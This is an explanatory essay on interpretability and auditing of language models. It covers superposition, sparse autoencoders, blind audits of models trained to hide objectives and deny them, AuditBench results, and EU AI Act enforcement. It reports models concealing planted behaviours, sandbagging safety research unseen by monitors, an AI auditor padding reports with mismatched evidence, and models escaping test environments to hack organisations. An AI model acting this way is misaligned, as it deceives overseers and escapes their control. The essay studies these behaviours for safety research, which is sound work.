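The weight for smoking in a logistic regression means the same thing for every patient, but a unit in a language model may contribute to different concepts in different texts. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has units, so concepts have to share units. Turner and his co-authors at the AI company Anthropic study how this sharing can create strong links between concepts that never occur together in real text. These links are useless or even harmful, but a reader who found a large weight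 between volcanoes and tax law would naturally take it for something the model had learned. The researchers studied these weights in a single-layer network far smaller than any commercial model.

Others now think the problem is less severe. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026) reports that single neurons, the units inside a network, are active only in limited circumstances, and that people can describe them briefly and predict when they will respond. The researchers work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and would benefit if this were true. But Shone and Dunlap, working in a programme run by Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026). One neuron they studied makes the word "John" more likely in two questions on unrelated topics, one about the password-cracking tool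 John the Ripper and the other about the author of the fourth Gospel. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

Even if every neuron has a clear function, a model has too many to read one by one. Llama 3.1 8B, the model with the "John" neuron, is small by current standards but has about 459,000 neurons. A full-time reader who spent a minute on each would need almost four years. Shone and Dunlap also found that a model usually recalls a fact through many neurons, so the reader would then have to work out how they combine, just as readers of MYCIN had to work out how its rules combined.

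### Asking the model about itself

Asking a model why it gave an answer is much quicker than tracing its computation, but the reply may be wrong. In March 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as schools teach. Its training texts contain many descriptions of people adding this way, but none of how the model itself adds.

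Training can also change what a model says about itself. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave language models hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring one country. At first, many models disclosed the behaviour when asked. The researchers collected these admissions, had another model rewrite them to remove the revealing parts, and trained the models on the results. The models then disclosed their behaviour far less often but still showed it.

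A model's denial that it has a hidden objective is weak evidence if training has made models with hidden objectives likely to deny them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model in 100 has a hidden objective and that all the others truthfully deny having one. If models with a hidden objective deny it 20% of the time, a denial lowers the chance of a hidden objective from 1% to 0.2%. If training has made them deny it 98% of the time, a denial lowers the chance only to 0.98%.

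Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this text, or have other models read it, for signs of trouble. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, expects this check to become less effective as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In November 2026, OpenAI also reported that its monitors had missed most cases in which GPT-6 Astra did worse work on safety research without saying so.

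### A blind audit in March 2025

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could find an objective that a model would not disclose. They trained a model to give whatever answers it had learned reward models prefer. A reward model is a program that scores another model's answers during training, in place of a human judge. The researchers wrote documents about invented flaws in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and trained the model on them. The model then put chocolate into unsuitable dishes. It also exploited flaws that appeared in the documents but that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggested that it had learned a general aim rather than a list of habits.

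Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its aim. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three identified the aim. The fourth could only send prompts and read the replies, and it failed to identify the aim.

The successful teams' tools included sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into features that people can try to name. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and texts about chocolate produce the activity (1, 0), texts about France (0, 1) and computer code (−1, −1). A text about French chocolate gives (1, 1). Someone who looked only at the first neuron would see it respond to both chocolate and code, in opposite directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that can have more features than the layer has neurons, here three. For each text it looks for feature strengths f that keep this cost low:

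cost = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fⱼ|

Here x is the real activity, x̂ is the activity rebuilt from the features, and λ is a penalty for using them. The penalty pushes the autoencoder to represent each text with as few features as possible. It would represent (1, 1) as chocolate plus France, and (−1, −1) as code alone. A researcher names each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest, so the name is a guess that still needs testing.

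Ordinary questioning could reveal symptoms, such as an odd recipe, but not what connected them. A team with a sparse autoencoder could look up which features were active during an odd answer and which training texts activated the same features. The training data contained the explanation, since documents about reward models' preferences described the flaws in plain English. All three successful teams used that data.

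The exercise does not show whether the weights or the data mattered more, because the losing team had neither. It also involved only one model, and the researchers had planted the objective using documents that described it. A company that accidentally gave a model a bad objective would probably have no such documents for an auditor to find.

Marks and his colleagues also found a technique that can reveal the model's hidden objective without access to its weights or training data. The auditor formats the prompt so that the model writes the user's next message instead of its own reply. The model had learned to hide its objective when answering as the assistant, but it may not do so when writing as someone else. Sheshadri and colleagues later tested the technique on many more models.

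### Levels of access

The exercise supports an argument that Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, had made a year earlier. They distinguish several kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to the auditor's own prompts | Test questions and attempts to provoke bad answers |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each word | Better-aimed attempts |
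| De facto white-box | Permission to run any analysis on the model, but not to copy it | Almost everything that full access allows |
| White-box | The weights and internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Mechanistic interpretability and a search for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the company's own test results | Tracing a fault to its cause |

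Auditors with black-box access can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, so they have to guess which ones matter. They also cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a company puts a filter in front of its model to block dangerous requests, they test the two together and cannot tell what the model would do if the filter failed. A developer who knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

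An auditor who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model most strongly towards a harmful answer, instead of trying changes one by one. The auditor can also train the model a little further to find out whether it lacks a dangerous ability or has learned not to show it.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every auditor should at least be able to run a black-box audit. Such an audit shows how a particular system behaves in practice, and the same method works on any model. The other paper's argument that auditors need more is compatible with this minimum. The earlier cases support both papers. Reporters measured COMPAS's errors without its formula, and the Michigan researchers did the same with Epic's sepsis scores, but both groups knew which outcome to compare with the scores. An auditor looking for an unknown objective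 has no such outcome to check against.

Companies object that wider access could leak their models. Casper and colleagues suggest having auditors run their analyses on the company's computers, work in a secure room, or sign legal agreements, much as defence experts examine DNA software under a protective order. They also want every audit report to state what access the auditors had. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether auditors who found no problems had examined the model's weights or only used a chat window.

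### AI systems that carry out audits

In the blind exercise, four teams of researchers audited one model. To compare auditing methods on a larger scale, Sheshadri and colleagues used an AI agent to audit 56 models, which they built by combining 14 hidden behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model to conceal them. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The researchers counted an investigation as successful if any guess was right. They ran 16 investigations of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, nearly 12,000 in total.

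| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that wrote many openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that set up conversations in which the model wrote the user's message | 53.2% |
| A helper model that wrote the first words of the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
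| A white-box tool that pushed the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were all black-box, while sparse autoencoders provided little benefit. This seems to weaken the argument that auditors need the weights, although the result depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. When they had used documents describing it, as in the 2025 exercise, and the weaker of the two concealment methods, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. When they had used example conversations, these tools made hardly any difference.

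Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce useful evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to draw the right conclusion from the evidence. A person with the same tools might do better, and so might a newer agent, since Claude Haiku 4.5 was a small model even when it came out. The study is therefore better evidence of how well one agent could use internal information than of how useful that information is.

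In audits of large language models, "black-box" access includes more than most outsiders get. To use the best tools, an auditor has to control how the prompt is formatted or write the start of the model's reply. Auditors can't use these tools if the company offers only a chat window.

No single tool was best for everything, so an auditor who relied on one would miss faults that another would have found easily. With Petri's transcripts, the agent recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it recognised models with a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 investigations with the transcripts, compared with 60 without them.

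### Internal activity described in words

Newer tools translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take in another model's internal activity and answer questions about it. In the AuditBench study, it was one of the two best white-box tools and improved on ordinary chat for eight of the 14 behaviours. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, lists words for the concepts a model is representing partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version and have released the code and an online demonstration that anyone can try.

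These tools let many more people look inside a model. A lawyer who could not interpret a list of numbers can read a list of words. But the lawyer has to trust the program that chose the words, and a description that sounds sensible may be false.

In *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, Yoo (2026) had a small language model act as an auditor and write reports on 60 passages of AI policy. For each report, the auditor could cite evidence from inside another model that had processed the same passage. When Yoo secretly swapped in internal evidence for a different passage, the auditor cited almost as much of it, 9.65 items per report compared with 10.13.

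Human reviewers rated 39 of the 60 reports with swapped evidence highly for correctness but also found that these reports seriously misused the evidence. The auditor could identify the policy correctly by reading the passage, then add irrelevant citations that made the report look better supported than it was. Only three of those 39 reports included a warning that the evidence was weak. A larger model would probably detect more of the mismatches, but a reader who cannot check the citations would not know whether it had.

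Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, argues that AI could help non-specialists, including courts, legislators and the public, question long technical records and identify the assumptions behind a decision. He also proposes that judges defer to government agencies that have audited their AI tools to a set standard. AI help with technical records would let more people ask good questions, but a judge who relied on an AI summary of an AI audit would depend on two models.

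An organisation can test an AI auditor by giving it the same planted-fault test as human reviewers, or by swapping the evidence, as Yoo did, and seeing whether the auditor objects. Designing these tests takes skill, but managers can easily understand the results. However, planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. The agent's best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, but did much worse on models that had learned it from example conversations. Nobody knows whether a real fault would be more like behaviour learned from documents or from conversations.

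### Language models built to be interpretable

Some researchers have tried to follow Cynthia Rudin's advice by building language models that people can interpret. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small models trained so that most of their weights were zero. Because so few connections remained, the researchers could trace how a model chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in computer code. But these models need far more computing power than equally capable ordinary models, so they cannot yet replace commercial ones.

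A concept bottleneck model must pass its calculation through concepts that people have defined, so an expert can inspect and change them (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026, *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*). A physician might correct "wheezing" from yes to no and see whether the diagnosis changes. This works well if somebody can list the relevant concepts in advance, but nobody can write a complete list for a model that answers questions about anything.

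Design changes that engineers introduced to help neural networks learn may also make them easier to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from Goodfire, Cammarata revisits an old image-recognition network in which researchers could understand almost none of the neurons in the last layer. After ordinary changes of this kind, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. If language models behave the same way, developers would not have to give up accuracy to make them more readable. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and even if each neuron were clear, researchers would still have to explain how hundreds of thousands of them work together.

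### What the European Commission may demand

Most companies choose who examines their models and how closely, but in the European Union the Commission has been able to overrule them since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request access to the most advanced models (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

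Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that providers of the most advanced models must also address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. The successful teams in the blind exercise had much more than a summary of training content, because they could search the data itself.

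Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. In October, the office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents during their own tests. OpenAI had disclosed in July that two of its models broke out of a test environment, reached the internet through an unknown software flaw and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

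On 4 December, Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could begin that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

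The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk, but Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers have disputed whether the Act extends that far. If it does not, the Commission could inspect a model once it was on sale but might have no authority over the tests in which these models caused damage.

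Access is also of little use without people to use it. The unit responsible for evaluating advanced models had 36 staff in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 staff in the AI Office's safety unit by late September. They may not all be engineers, and they have to cover every major developer. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff, but it has no comparable legal power to demand access. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, has complained that the Commission's enforcement is not at the level he would like.

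### Where the specialists work

The companies that build the most capable models also employ many of the people who know how to study the models' internal workings. These companies have the weights, training data and computing power, and they can examine a model before announcing it. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods require the weights, which companies often keep secret for their most powerful models. The methods also require specialist knowledge, so people outside the field rarely use them.

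Expertise is concentrated here on a larger scale than at Digital, which depended on XCON but could train more people to maintain it. A hospital or court that uses a commercial language model cannot train people to examine the model's weights because it does not have them. It can hire people to test the model's answers, which is worth doing, but it depends on the developer to investigate why the model gave them.

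Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has investigated the recent hacking incidents and another incident during cyber tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. The team knows the models well and can examine what was happening inside them. But it works for the company whose product is at fault, and outsiders without the weights cannot repeat its analysis. Bank supervisors would not call this "effective challenge", because the reviewers lack independence.

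The developers also decide what the specialists work on. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks towards practical safety problems (Smith, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic a year later. The companies have good reasons for this shift, since they need to catch misbehaviour in models that people already use. But a monitor that works inside Anthropic does not help a regulator interpret Claude, and regulators have less influence than the companies over what the specialists work on.

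University researchers also study models whose weights anyone can download, and the AuditBench team released its 56 models and its agent so that others can test their own methods. Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat, two quantitative analysts at Barclays, have developed a way to monitor AI with mechanistic interpretability. They discussed it in a podcast, which Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) introduce in *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*. A podcast is little evidence of how well the method works, but banks have a strong reason to develop such methods because American supervisors left generative AI out of their new guidance on model risk. A bank can look inside a model only if it can obtain the weights or the supplier cooperates.
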